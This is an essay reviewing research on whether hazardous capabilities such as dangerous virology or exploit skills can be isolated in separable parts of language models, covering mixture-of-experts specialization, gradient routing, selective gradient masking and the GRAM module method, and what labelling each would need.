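These networks are tiny and learn only two subjects, while a language model learns thousands. But the networks needed a lot of pressure to specialize, even in experiments set up to make specialization easy.

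### Whether hazardous text meets the conditions

Hazardous work needs different computations from ordinary work only if its hazardous part includes a distinct skill. Turning a browser crash into an exploit may be such a skill. But recalling a fact about a dangerous virus probably takes the same kind of computation as recalling one about a harmless virus. The smaller the hazardous part is, the less training pushes a network to build separate machinery for it.

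The hazardous and benign inputs are also closely related. A paper on a dangerous pathogen contains general virology, laboratory methods and statistics, and a description of an exploit contains ordinary code. A network therefore learns hazardous material mostly alongside closely related benign material. It also sees plenty of benign virology on its own, which could allow some separation, but these inputs are far less independent than the digits Béna and Goodman used.

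Hazardous text rarely appears alongside recipes or poetry, which can lead a network to store these subjects together rather than separate them. Networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting several concepts share neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Sharing causes little interference when the concepts are seldom active at the same time. A network could therefore store some virology in neurons it also uses for cookery, and a developer who switched off those neurons would damage both.

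A shortage of resources can likewise either separate skills or mix them together. It made Béna and Goodman's modules divide the work because neither could do all of it, but it can also lead a large network to pack more concepts into the same neurons. Specialization in Béna and Goodman's network also dropped as soon as the modules exchanged a lot of information. Communication is not scarce in a transformer, the design behind most language models, because every component reads from one running set of numbers and adds its own output to it.

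By these conditions, an ordinary language model might form a part for virology or computer security as a whole, but it seems much less likely to form one for just the hazardous fraction of either subject.

### Hazard as a judgement about use

The main argument against separation is that each step of pretraining depends only on the text and the current parameters, not on what a reader might do with the text. If the same passage on how a virus enters cells appeared in a vaccine manual and in an attacker's notes, the network would learn the same thing from both.

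People judge a text hazardous by how it could be used, so hazard can shape a network only through textual features that hazardous texts share, such as vocabulary, subject or layout. Any part of the network that formed around those features would also process harmless texts that have them.

Hazardous texts may have enough in common for ordinary training to separate them from the rest. Small classifiers worked well enough for O'Brien and colleagues to filter biology texts and for Rathi and Radford to filter medical ones, so a large language model should also have enough information to make such distinctions.

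However, the classifiers learned this distinction from labelled examples, and different labels could have taught them to sort the same documents by language, date, journal or difficulty. Next-word prediction favours the distinctions that most improve predictions, and hazard may not be among them. Even with labels, the line between hazardous and harmless text is unclear, as the disagreements among the security experts in *CyberDualEval* showed.

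The reply is most convincing where hazardous writing is a distinct genre. Exploit write-ups have a recognisable style and much unusual code, whereas a paper on a dangerous pathogen reads much like any other virology paper. A network might therefore separate some attack-related text more easily than hazardous biology, even though attacks depend heavily on ordinary programming. But the network would then have separated a style of writing, so switching off the part that handles that style might leave most of the skill in place.

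### What experts specialize in

A *mixture-of-experts* model is the natural place to look for parts that organise themselves. Each layer contains many small networks, called *experts*, and a *router* that sends each token to a few of them. Developers do not assign subjects to the experts, so any division of labour arises during training. Researchers disagree about whether experts come to specialise by subject, with one handling medicine and another law, for example.

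A 2024 study of the OpenMoE model concluded that its router chose experts mostly by the token, whatever the context. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) think that this model had not trained for long enough. They found that the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but that the overlap shrank in later layers.

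Their explanation is geometric. The router multiplies a token's activations h by a fixed matrix P and chooses the experts with the highest scores. For any two tokens,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

so tokens with nearly the same activations get nearly the same scores. (The paper proves a tighter version of this bound.) The reverse does not hold, because tokens with very different activations can still go to the same experts. A router therefore can't separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology unless the model already represents them differently, and it may send them to the same experts even then.

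Routing also doesn't reliably show where a skill is. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts on unrelated subjects could activate nearly the same experts in deep layers while the model processed them, but different experts once it began to answer. A developer who identified the "virology experts" by which ones activated while the model processed questions could switch off the wrong ones.

Studies of individual experts have found few that cover a whole subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text on which each was most active. They conclude that experts perform narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Such an expert is useful for both hazardous and harmless papers.

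In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) go further and argue that a typical expert covers many unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 concepts in the model's activations that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, all 20 should fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open research model. Random assignment would have given about 16.6, so the experts were only somewhat coherent. Each figure comes from a single layer.

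They offer two explanations. One is superposition, since topics that share an expert interfere less if they are unrelated. The other is *load balancing*, a penalty that developers commonly add during training to keep every expert in use. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the penalty spreads tokens from the same subject over many experts. Standard training of these models therefore often discourages separation by topic.

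*Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router choosing at random would use all the experts evenly, so even use does not show that they have specialized. In the paper's text classification experiments, load balancing evened out how often each expert was used but hardly changed how far single tasks dominated the experts' training. Rewarding the router for grouping examples that pull the parameters in similar directions produced more specialization. On web text, that reward would probably group hazardous virology with ordinary virology, since both call for similar changes to the parameters.

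Heavy use of a few experts does not show specialization by subject either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick summarize several studies in which a small group of experts did most of the work in every subject, while some of the others responded to particular subjects. This looks a little like a large set of shared skills plus small specialist parts. However, those studies used short test questions, and how often the router chooses an expert is a poor measure of how much a skill depends on that expert.

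### Specialization among neurons

The results are different for single neurons inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed to the output on a given kind of text. The score combines how active the neuron is, how strongly it affects its expert's output and how much weight the router gives that expert. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code.

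Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random selection. So medicine and code use partly different neurons, but they share more than they would by chance. Between 28% and 40% of a domain's top neurons appeared in no other domain's list. Most of these exclusive neurons were in a minority of experts, but those experts were also used for other domains. This may explain why some researchers see specialization in routing and others do not.

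This is the best evidence here that training separates subjects without labels. Zhou and colleagues also report that the models rely on a domain's top neurons, because switching those neurons off hurts performance. But medicine and code are very different subjects. Isolating a hazardous capability would require separating two kinds of virology or two kinds of security work, which probably overlap much more.

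The top neurons also differed by format. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice questions and text for the model to continue shared about 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. One would expect this if training groups text by whatever helps prediction. A search for hazardous neurons using WMDP, whose questions are multiple choice, would therefore also pick up some neurons for answering multiple-choice questions.

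Zhou and colleagues also tracked how neurons ranked by importance during training. The ranking kept changing during pretraining, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between one saved version and the next, but barely changed in the later stages, where the correlations were above 0.99. The gaps between saved versions may not be comparable, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The pattern suggests that a developer who wants a separate hazardous part would have to influence pretraining, because later training mostly leaves the organisation unchanged.

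### Training that encourages separate parts

Developers can encourage separation without labelling any text as hazardous, for example by penalising connections between groups of neurons. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) reports that earlier work of this kind produced clearly separated clusters, but that these did not reliably specialise more than similar groups in ordinary networks. Béna and Goodman also found in their experiments that separate wiring did not guarantee separate functions.

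Rossigneux and Haroun made the modules of an image classifier compete instead. For each image, only the most active module in a layer stays on. An added training objective rewards the network for clearly favoring one module per image and for using all the modules about equally over many images. Accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and images from related categories went to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. Some modules responded mainly to dogs and others to vehicles.

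The modules corresponded to what the images showed. A module for vehicles would presumably cover both ambulances and tanks, because they differ mostly in how people use them.

The same study trained networks in which all modules stayed on. Those modules also became associated with certain categories, but they did not work well alone because they depended on one another. A module can therefore look specialized when it is only one part of a skill spread across the layer.

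The closest approach to this for language models is EMO, a mixture-of-experts model from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses no subject labels and relies on documents usually staying on one subject. During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document, with the pool's size varying at random, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The load-balancing penalty is calculated over many documents at once, so it no longer pushes tokens from the same document toward different experts.

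EMO has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. It scored slightly below an otherwise similar model with ordinary routing on four of five sets of tests and slightly above it on the fifth. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups corresponded to subjects, such as health or US politics, while the ordinary model's groups corresponded to things like prepositions and definite articles.

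EMO could also work with only some of its experts. When it used only the most relevant quarter of them for each subject, its scores fell by about 1 percentage point, and with an eighth they fell by about 3. The ordinary model's scores fell by about 10 points with a quarter and 15 with an eighth. So a simple rule about documents can produce parts that correspond to subjects without making the whole model much worse.

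Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off experts for risky subjects such as biomedicine in some settings, as an alternative to filtering data. They propose this as future work, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would isolate a hazard:

- A document about a dangerous pathogen uses one pool for all its contents, so its general virology and its hazardous details train the same experts.
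- A quarter of the experts may be enough for health questions even if the other three quarters could answer many of them too. Keeping a skill with few parts does not show that removing those parts removes the skill.
- One expert is always on, and all subjects share the rest of the network, including the components that combine information from different words.
- The researchers needed examples from a subject to find its experts, although a handful was enough. A developer would still need examples of the hazard.

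The third point may matter less than it seems, because a developer wants to leave the shared components on if they contain only shared skills. But nothing in the training forces hazardous knowledge out of those components.

### Keeping a skill, removing it and detecting it

Ordinary language models have no experts to switch off, so researchers have to look for skills among their neurons. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a model for use on Python, targeted pruning worked no better than random pruning, but they were testing how to keep a skill rather than how to remove one. Retraining on Python may also have hidden an early advantage of targeted pruning by rebuilding what random pruning had destroyed.

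The Python study did not measure what the pruned models could do outside Python, so it doesn't show whether they lost their other skills. To learn about hazards, researchers would need to do the reverse and try to remove Python while keeping everything else. Python would be a good stand-in for a hazard because a model could keep its general knowledge of programming through other languages. If removing the Python neurons also ruined the model's JavaScript, the two skills would share those neurons.

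Michaud and colleagues had more success with their parity puzzles when they trained the network further before pruning it. They trained it on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the total size of each neuron's connections. The penalty shrank neurons that contributed little to that skill towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill could no longer be recovered at any level of pruning.

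This shows that entangled skills can be separated, at least in small networks. But the researchers had to choose one narrow skill to keep, while a developer worried about hazards wants to remove one narrow skill and keep nearly everything else. A penalty that removes whatever the model doesn't need for the retained text would leave in place any part of the hazardous skill that benign work also uses. If most of the skill is shared, removing only the rest might be the best a developer could hope for.

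Researchers can also look for skills with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to one recognisable concept, called a *feature*. Lasy and colleagues used features of this kind to predict routing. Finding a feature that was active only on text about dangerous pathogens would not necessarily mean that researchers had found the hazardous part of the network.

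But a feature that detects a topic is not necessarily part of what makes the model good at it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, had a good internal detector for medical words but very little medical knowledge. A detector for pathogens would also miss planning and troubleshooting, which may be much of the skill behind a hazardous project.

Suppressing a feature is a better test than finding one, because it shows whether the model uses the feature. But a lower score afterwards can mean that the model no longer identifies the subject and so doesn't use information it still stores, much as RMU disrupted activations without erasing all the underlying information. A feature for pathogens would presumably also be active on questions about vaccines, so suppressing it could worsen answers about both subjects.

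Herbst and colleagues faced a similar problem with experts, because the router may choose an expert whose output is close to zero. Being chosen does not show that the expert did anything, so they looked at what each expert added to the model's running set of numbers and how this changed the prediction. A search for hazardous parts would need to meet at least that standard.

### A test against filtered data

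A direct test would compare two models of the same design and size, one trained on all the text and the other on the same text without the hazardous documents. Researchers would look for separate parts in the first model without using hazard labels, for example by grouping experts that tend to activate together. They would then use a few hazardous examples to find the part most relevant to them, switch it off and compare the result with the second model.

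Roland and colleagues made this kind of comparison with compute ratios, but labels on their data determined which module learned each field. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for a part that formed without labels. A value of 1 is the full model's performance.

| Model | Hazardous text | General virology | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on filtered data | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
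| Part switched off, hazard stored separately | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Part switched off, it served all of virology | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Part switched off, unrelated subjects shared it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Part switched off, skill spread over the network | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only the second row would support the separability claim. General virology is the most important column, because without it the second and third rows would look almost the same. Most published tests of separation compare subjects as far apart as medicine and code, so they cannot distinguish between those two outcomes.

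The filtered model also shows how large a drop in performance to expect from ablation. If it scored 0.9 on hazardous text, it would have learned most of that text's content from other sources, so switching off even a perfectly separate hazardous part would make little difference. A small drop after ablation would then be evidence that the hazardous part is small, not that it is inseparable.

A few controls would make the result more convincing. Researchers could switch off random parts of the same size to measure how much damage any removal does. They could pick the part using one set of hazardous examples and test it on another, since a search through thousands of parts will turn up some that match by luck. They could also compare how fast the ablated and filtered models relearn the hazardous text, as with unlearned models. They would need more than one pair of models, because Michaud and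 colleagues found that entanglement in their puzzles depended on the random starting point.

EMO would be a good candidate because it already has parts that correspond to subjects. Judging by how those parts form, the third row is the most likely outcome for biology, with the hazardous knowledge and most of the virology disappearing together. For cybersecurity, the last row seems at least as likely, because so much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

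## How much labelling it takes to isolate a capability

Ordinary training probably won't store hazardous knowledge in a separate part of a network, but a developer can use labels to control where the network stores what it learns. In *gradient routing*, the developer labels some of the training data, sets aside part of the network and lets the labelled examples update only that part. Deleting that part after training should remove whatever the model learned from those examples.

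*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, after a network makes a prediction, an algorithm works backwards through the network to compute a *gradient*, a measure of how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a chosen weight at each connection along the way. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, while a weight of 0 stops the gradient from passing through that connection. The developer can choose different weights for each example.

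The example still passes forwards through the whole network, so the removable part can use what the rest has learned, such as grammar and general biology in the case of a part for virology. In principle, the removable part has to add only what the rest of the model lacks, which could be very little if the thinness claim is right.

Routing can separate skills that a network would otherwise learn together. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other. Normally, a network that has learned to compress one set of digits also does well on the other, presumably because both consist of similar strokes. After routing, a decoder that received only the half for 5 to 9 produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

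### Absorption

A developer who can label hazardous text could also filter it out of the training data. The main reason to route it to one part of the network instead is *absorption*, the tendency of a network to learn unlabelled examples in a part that labelled examples have already specialized. Once a part predicts labelled virology text well, it also helps predict unlabelled virology text, so training mostly adjusts that part and leaves less error for the other parameters to correct. Filtering doesn't compensate for missed labels in this way, and the model learns from every document the filter misses.

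Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a single word. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, whenever the next token was "California", let the gradient pass through only one of the numbers that its middle and later layers output. After training, the token most closely associated with that number was "California". The next closest tokens included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had restricted the gradient only for "California".

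This helps a developer who has missed some hazardous text, but it also shows how absorption could blur the boundary of a hazard, since Oregon is not in California. If a developer labelled only the hazardous passages about a virus, the network might store unlabelled, harmless virology in the same removable part.

### Removing Spanish with missing labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocks gradients on their way through the network, which also distorts the updates to parameters further back. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard those for the parameters they want to protect. They divide the training data into three groups:

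| Training text | Prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Whole network | Only the removable part |
| Labelled as harmless | Removable part switched off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The training described in the second row teaches the rest of the network to work without the removable part. This training requires some reliable examples of harmless text, so the method needs those as well as examples of the target.

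For a test with known labels, researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the models' Spanish. The removable part consisted of 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words. The researchers then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories.

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million Spanish tokens could update any parameter in the model. After the researchers deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. In their largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

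Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption directly. They gave a trained model new stories without any masking and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish stories would mostly change the removable part, and English stories would mostly change the rest. But the rest received updates of similar size from both languages. This supports absorption but doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

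The test was easy compared with isolating hazardous virology. Spanish and English use mostly different words, so a network is likely to process them differently, whereas hazardous and harmless virology use nearly the same words. The unlabelled Spanish stories were also a random sample of all the Spanish, while the documents a real classifier misses will tend to be the least obvious ones.

### What removing biology did to neighbouring fields

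A second experiment by Shilov and colleagues is closer to the problem of dual-use knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

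The table gives the compute penalty, which is roughly one minus the compute ratio, so a penalty of 0% matches an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps and so saw more general text.

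The middle column measures how much removing one field harms its neighbours, which is rarely measured. The neighbouring fields lost only 7% when the biology articles were left out, so most of the model's medical knowledge did not depend on those articles. They lost 38% under masking, even though the model still trained on every medical article. Shilov and colleagues see masking as a good compromise, since the model lost more biology than under either filter and kept more medicine than under the strict one. The extra damage probably occurred because medical articles contain a lot of biology that medicine also depends on, and absorption stored some of it in the part that the researchers deleted.

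The removal was hard to reverse. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match the original model's loss on biology. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. But the masked model recovered faster at first than a less fully trained filtered model, so some of its biology knowledge may have remained easy to recover.

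The masked model was already bad at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. The removable part was too small, or too limited by the frozen parameters around it, to learn the subject properly. When the researchers enlarged it and let biology text update some of the shared parameters, the penalty fell to 30% before deletion and to 88% after it. The model apparently had to adapt its shared parameters to learn the field well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is a small addition to a finished set of shared skills.

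### Removable modules for four fields

Roland and colleagues applied these ideas to several fields at once in a method they call GRAM, for *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*. Each layer of a transformer contains a large block of neurons, and GRAM adds a much smaller block beside it for each field. The output of the combined layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the input to the layer, E₁ is the large core block and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core's switch is always 1, and setting a module's switch to 0 removes that module's contribution. Four modules allow 16 combinations from a single training run.

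The label on each batch of training text determines which parts take part:

- For general text, the core is active and learns. With a fixed probability, one random module is also active and learns, which accustoms the core to working with modules on or off.
- For text from a specialised field, the core and that field's module are both active. The module always learns, while the core and the other shared parameters learn only with a certain probability.

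Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method more simply, with the shared parameters frozen on all dual-use text. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues froze them only half the time. They also drew virology batches three times as often as virology's share of the text, so the shared parameters learned from virology about one and a half times as often as in an ordinary run. Deleting the module still removed nearly as much virology knowledge as filtering did, probably because the module was active on every virology batch and had already learned much of what the batches contained.

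In experiments on children's stories sorted by topic, freezing the shared parameters during training on the specialised topics improved isolation but reduced performance on the isolated topic, so a developer has to trade one against the other. When the shared parameters never learned from the specialised topics, the compute ratio on a topic was 0.88 with its module on and 0.69 with its module off. When they always learned from those topics, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

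### The experiment with 800 million parameters

For the realistic test, Roland and colleagues used the mix described earlier, with 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million per field. The four fields were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare language that stood in for a company's private code. The general text was mostly educational web pages and other code. It also included 160 million tokens of scientific papers on other subjects, so that the modules could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like.

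They compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first, data filtering, required a separate model for each of five combinations of fields. The second used LoRA, which attaches small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a frozen model. They trained a model on general text only, then fitted one adapter for each field. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it reads text from the unwanted field.

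On general text, filtering had a compute ratio of 0.99, and GRAM and LoRA were close to that. With its virology module fully on, GRAM reached about 0.98 on virology, and LoRA reached about 0.95. With the modules or adapters off, both did about as badly on the removed fields as models that had never seen them, and this was still true after a small amount of fine-tuning meant to restore those fields. MaxEnt also lowered performance on the removed fields, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance.

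The version with children's stories used models of 26 million parameters and had the same pattern:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that was never trained on the stories about aliens or deadlines predicted them as well as the full model did 78% of the way through its training. Most of what the model needed to predict stories on a new topic was general storytelling skill, which is what we would expect if only a small part of a field's skills were specific to it.

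LoRA's success at the larger scale is some evidence for the same idea in real fields. The base model was trained on general text without the four specialised collections, and adding an adapter with about 6% as many parameters brought its performance on virology almost to the level of ordinary training. Shared skills plus a small addition were enough to predict virology papers. But the base model's training text presumably included educational web pages about viruses, so the adapter did not have to supply all the relevant knowledge.

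GRAM did better than LoRA when several fields were enabled at once. It performed equally well on virology with all four modules active as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with more than one active. LoRA generally got worse when the researchers added several adapters together. Roland and colleagues caution that this is a single experiment.

### Which words the removed modules supplied

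In the three short sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, removing a module raised the loss mainly on technical terms. These were words such as "latency", "expression" and "viral" in the virology sentence, and "fission" and "scission" in the nuclear one. Switching the module back on lowered the loss on these words almost to its original level.

These words are ordinary vocabulary in each field. Vaccine researchers use "latency" just as people with bad intentions do. The sentences show that a few words can be enough to distinguish a field from general text, but nothing in them separates a hazardous part from the rest of the field.

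Shilov and colleagues found instead that masking moderately raised the loss on a wide range of tokens across their whole set of biology articles. The two findings may be compatible, because their model had lost nearly all its knowledge of biology, and a model without that knowledge will also predict the less technical words around it badly. Three sentences are also too few to establish how sparse the effect usually is.

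### Half the labels

Roland and colleagues tested absorption in 400-million-parameter models by discarding the labels on half of the training text. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM trained on it with every module on and no parameters frozen.

| Method | General text | Removed fields |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 |

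With half the hazardous documents still in its training data, the filtered model kept most of its ability in the fields that filtering was meant to remove. GRAM was trained on the same documents but lost much more of that ability when the researchers deleted its modules. If reducible loss falls as steps^−0.3, as in the earlier illustration, GRAM's loss on the removed fields would be about 17% higher than the full model's, while the filtered model's would be only about 5% higher.

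The comparison makes filtering look worse than it would be in practice. A developer with labels on a random half of the documents would use them to train a classifier to find the rest. Small classifiers did this fairly well for biology and medicine in the filtering studies. GRAM would then have an advantage only on the documents the classifier missed, which would no longer be a random sample.

Absorption works rather like a built-in classifier that sorts unlabelled text by whether the specialized part helps to predict it. It can therefore make up for missing labels only where the network already processes the labelled and unlabelled documents in similar ways. Roland and colleagues leave non-random labelling errors, the kind a developer should expect, to future work. GRAM also needed much smaller modules in this test than in the main one, so a developer could not just reuse settings that had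 worked with complete labels.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In their last experiment, Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed fields. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. The filtered models stayed close to ordinary ones on general text and on virology, which was kept in their training data. GRAM and LoRA gave similar results to filtering at every size.

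If the researchers are right that field-specific learning accounts for a growing share of the gains in larger models, the same could be true of hazardous details within a field. A model with 5 billion parameters may still be learning general virology, with the hazardous details making a measurable difference only in larger models. A small hazardous part in today's experiments would then reflect model size as much as the nature of the task.

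Some of the widening could also arise because larger models are on a flatter part of the loss curve, where the same difference in loss corresponds to more training. Suppose that removing a field always raises the loss by 0.1, that reducible loss falls as steps^−0.3, and that its final size follows the Chinchilla formula. The compute ratio would then be about 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.57 for the largest, even though the field-specific gap in loss had not grown. The ratio is still useful as a measure of how much training the removed text was worth, but a falling ratio alone doesn't show that the specific part of the field has become larger.

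Larger filtered models also recovered less of the removed fields when fine-tuned, partly because the researchers used the same half a million or so tokens of fine-tuning text at every size. This was more than a fifth of the virology text available to the smallest model but only about 0.2% of that available to the largest. An attacker who wanted to restore those fields in a larger model would presumably use more text.

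Some of the evidence from the largest models is also weak. Roland and colleagues trained three models of each type at the smaller sizes but only one at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so they cannot estimate random variation at those two sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module kept. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients, which they made without adjusting how often the specialised text appeared in training.

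Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. The series also tested only text prediction. A model that predicts virology papers less well will probably be less helpful in a virology laboratory, but nobody has tested these models on laboratory planning or on writing exploits.

### A field is not a hazard

None of these experiments isolated the hazardous part of a capability. The virology module learned from virology papers in general, most of them presumably harmless. The cybersecurity module learned from papers on security, networking and operating systems, which include much that every system administrator should know. Switching off a module removes this knowledge for everyone who uses that version of the model. This may be acceptable for access control, because a vetted laboratory can receive the version with the module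 on. But the experiments don't show whether the hazardous part is small and separable, because they measured something much larger than that part.

Roland and colleagues concede that where unwanted and wanted capabilities overlap heavily, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". They give biology and virology as a possible example, where the trade-off might be too steep even for filtering. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem and says it has not used GRAM in any production model. Dangerous and harmless work on the same virus must overlap even more than biology and virology do.

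The general text in the GRAM experiments was also too broad to reveal much damage in neighbouring fields. The compute ratio on web pages and assorted code could stay near 1 even if the model had become noticeably worse at cell biology. The Wikipedia experiment did measure neighbouring fields, where the penalty was 38%.

In principle, a developer could apply the same methods to a hazard by labelling only the hazardous passages. The module would learn from those, and the rest of the network would learn ordinary virology. The number of modules would probably not be an obstacle, because GRAM still separated removed topics from retained ones when Roland and colleagues increased the number of story topics with their own modules from 4 to 20. Long documents with a few dangerous lines would probably not be an obstacle either, since gradient routing can treat each token differently.

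Absorption would be more of a problem. When the developer is isolating a whole field, absorption pulls unlabelled virology into the module, which is what the developer wants. But if the target is a single hazard, the unlabelled text most similar to the labelled passages is ordinary virology. To keep ordinary virology in the shared parameters, the developer would need many labelled examples of harmless virology and would have to train on them with the module off, as Shilov and colleagues did with their harmless text. The more similar the two kinds of text are, the more examples the developer would probably need, and the more expertise it would take to choose them.

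### Who could label the hazard

The labels in these experiments took almost no effort to produce, because databases and code collections already sort papers and programs by subject, and Wikipedia has an automatic topic classifier. But no archive sorts papers by how much they would help an attacker, so someone would have to judge each passage.

Specialists are the obvious choice for labelling, but there are too few of them to read a web-sized collection, and they disagree, as the security experts in *CyberDualEval* did. Language models can read everything, but the model that Anthropic found most accurate on artificial weapons documents was unreliable on real ones. It is more realistic to have specialists label a sample and a classifier use their labels to classify the rest.

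According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier used for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Routing based on such labels would send more ordinary text than target text to the removable part. Absorption cannot correct this error, because it only helps with hazardous text that the labels miss.

Precise labels also become harder to get as the hazardous part shrinks. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of hazardous passages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one passage in five is hazardous, 83% of the passages it flags are hazardous. If one in fifty is, that share falls to 29%. So if dangerous capabilities do contain only a small hazardous part, removing it would sacrifice little else, but labelling it accurately would be hard.

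A developer could respond by labelling only the clearest cases and relying on absorption for the rest. This looks promising because, in the experiments with missing labels, half the labels or fewer were enough to specialize a part. But the clearest cases would be the most explicit and technical passages, leaving unlabelled those that read like ordinary research. A network would probably not store these with the explicit ones.

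Researchers could test this without any dangerous text. They could choose one harmless group of viruses to stand in for the hazard, route only the passages about it to the removable part of the model, and measure how deleting that part affects what the model knows about the rest of virology. To find out how many labels absorption can replace, they could remove labels from the least obvious passages first, instead of at random. Repeating the experiment with labels from several specialists working separately would show how much the contents of the removable part depend on who labelled the passages.
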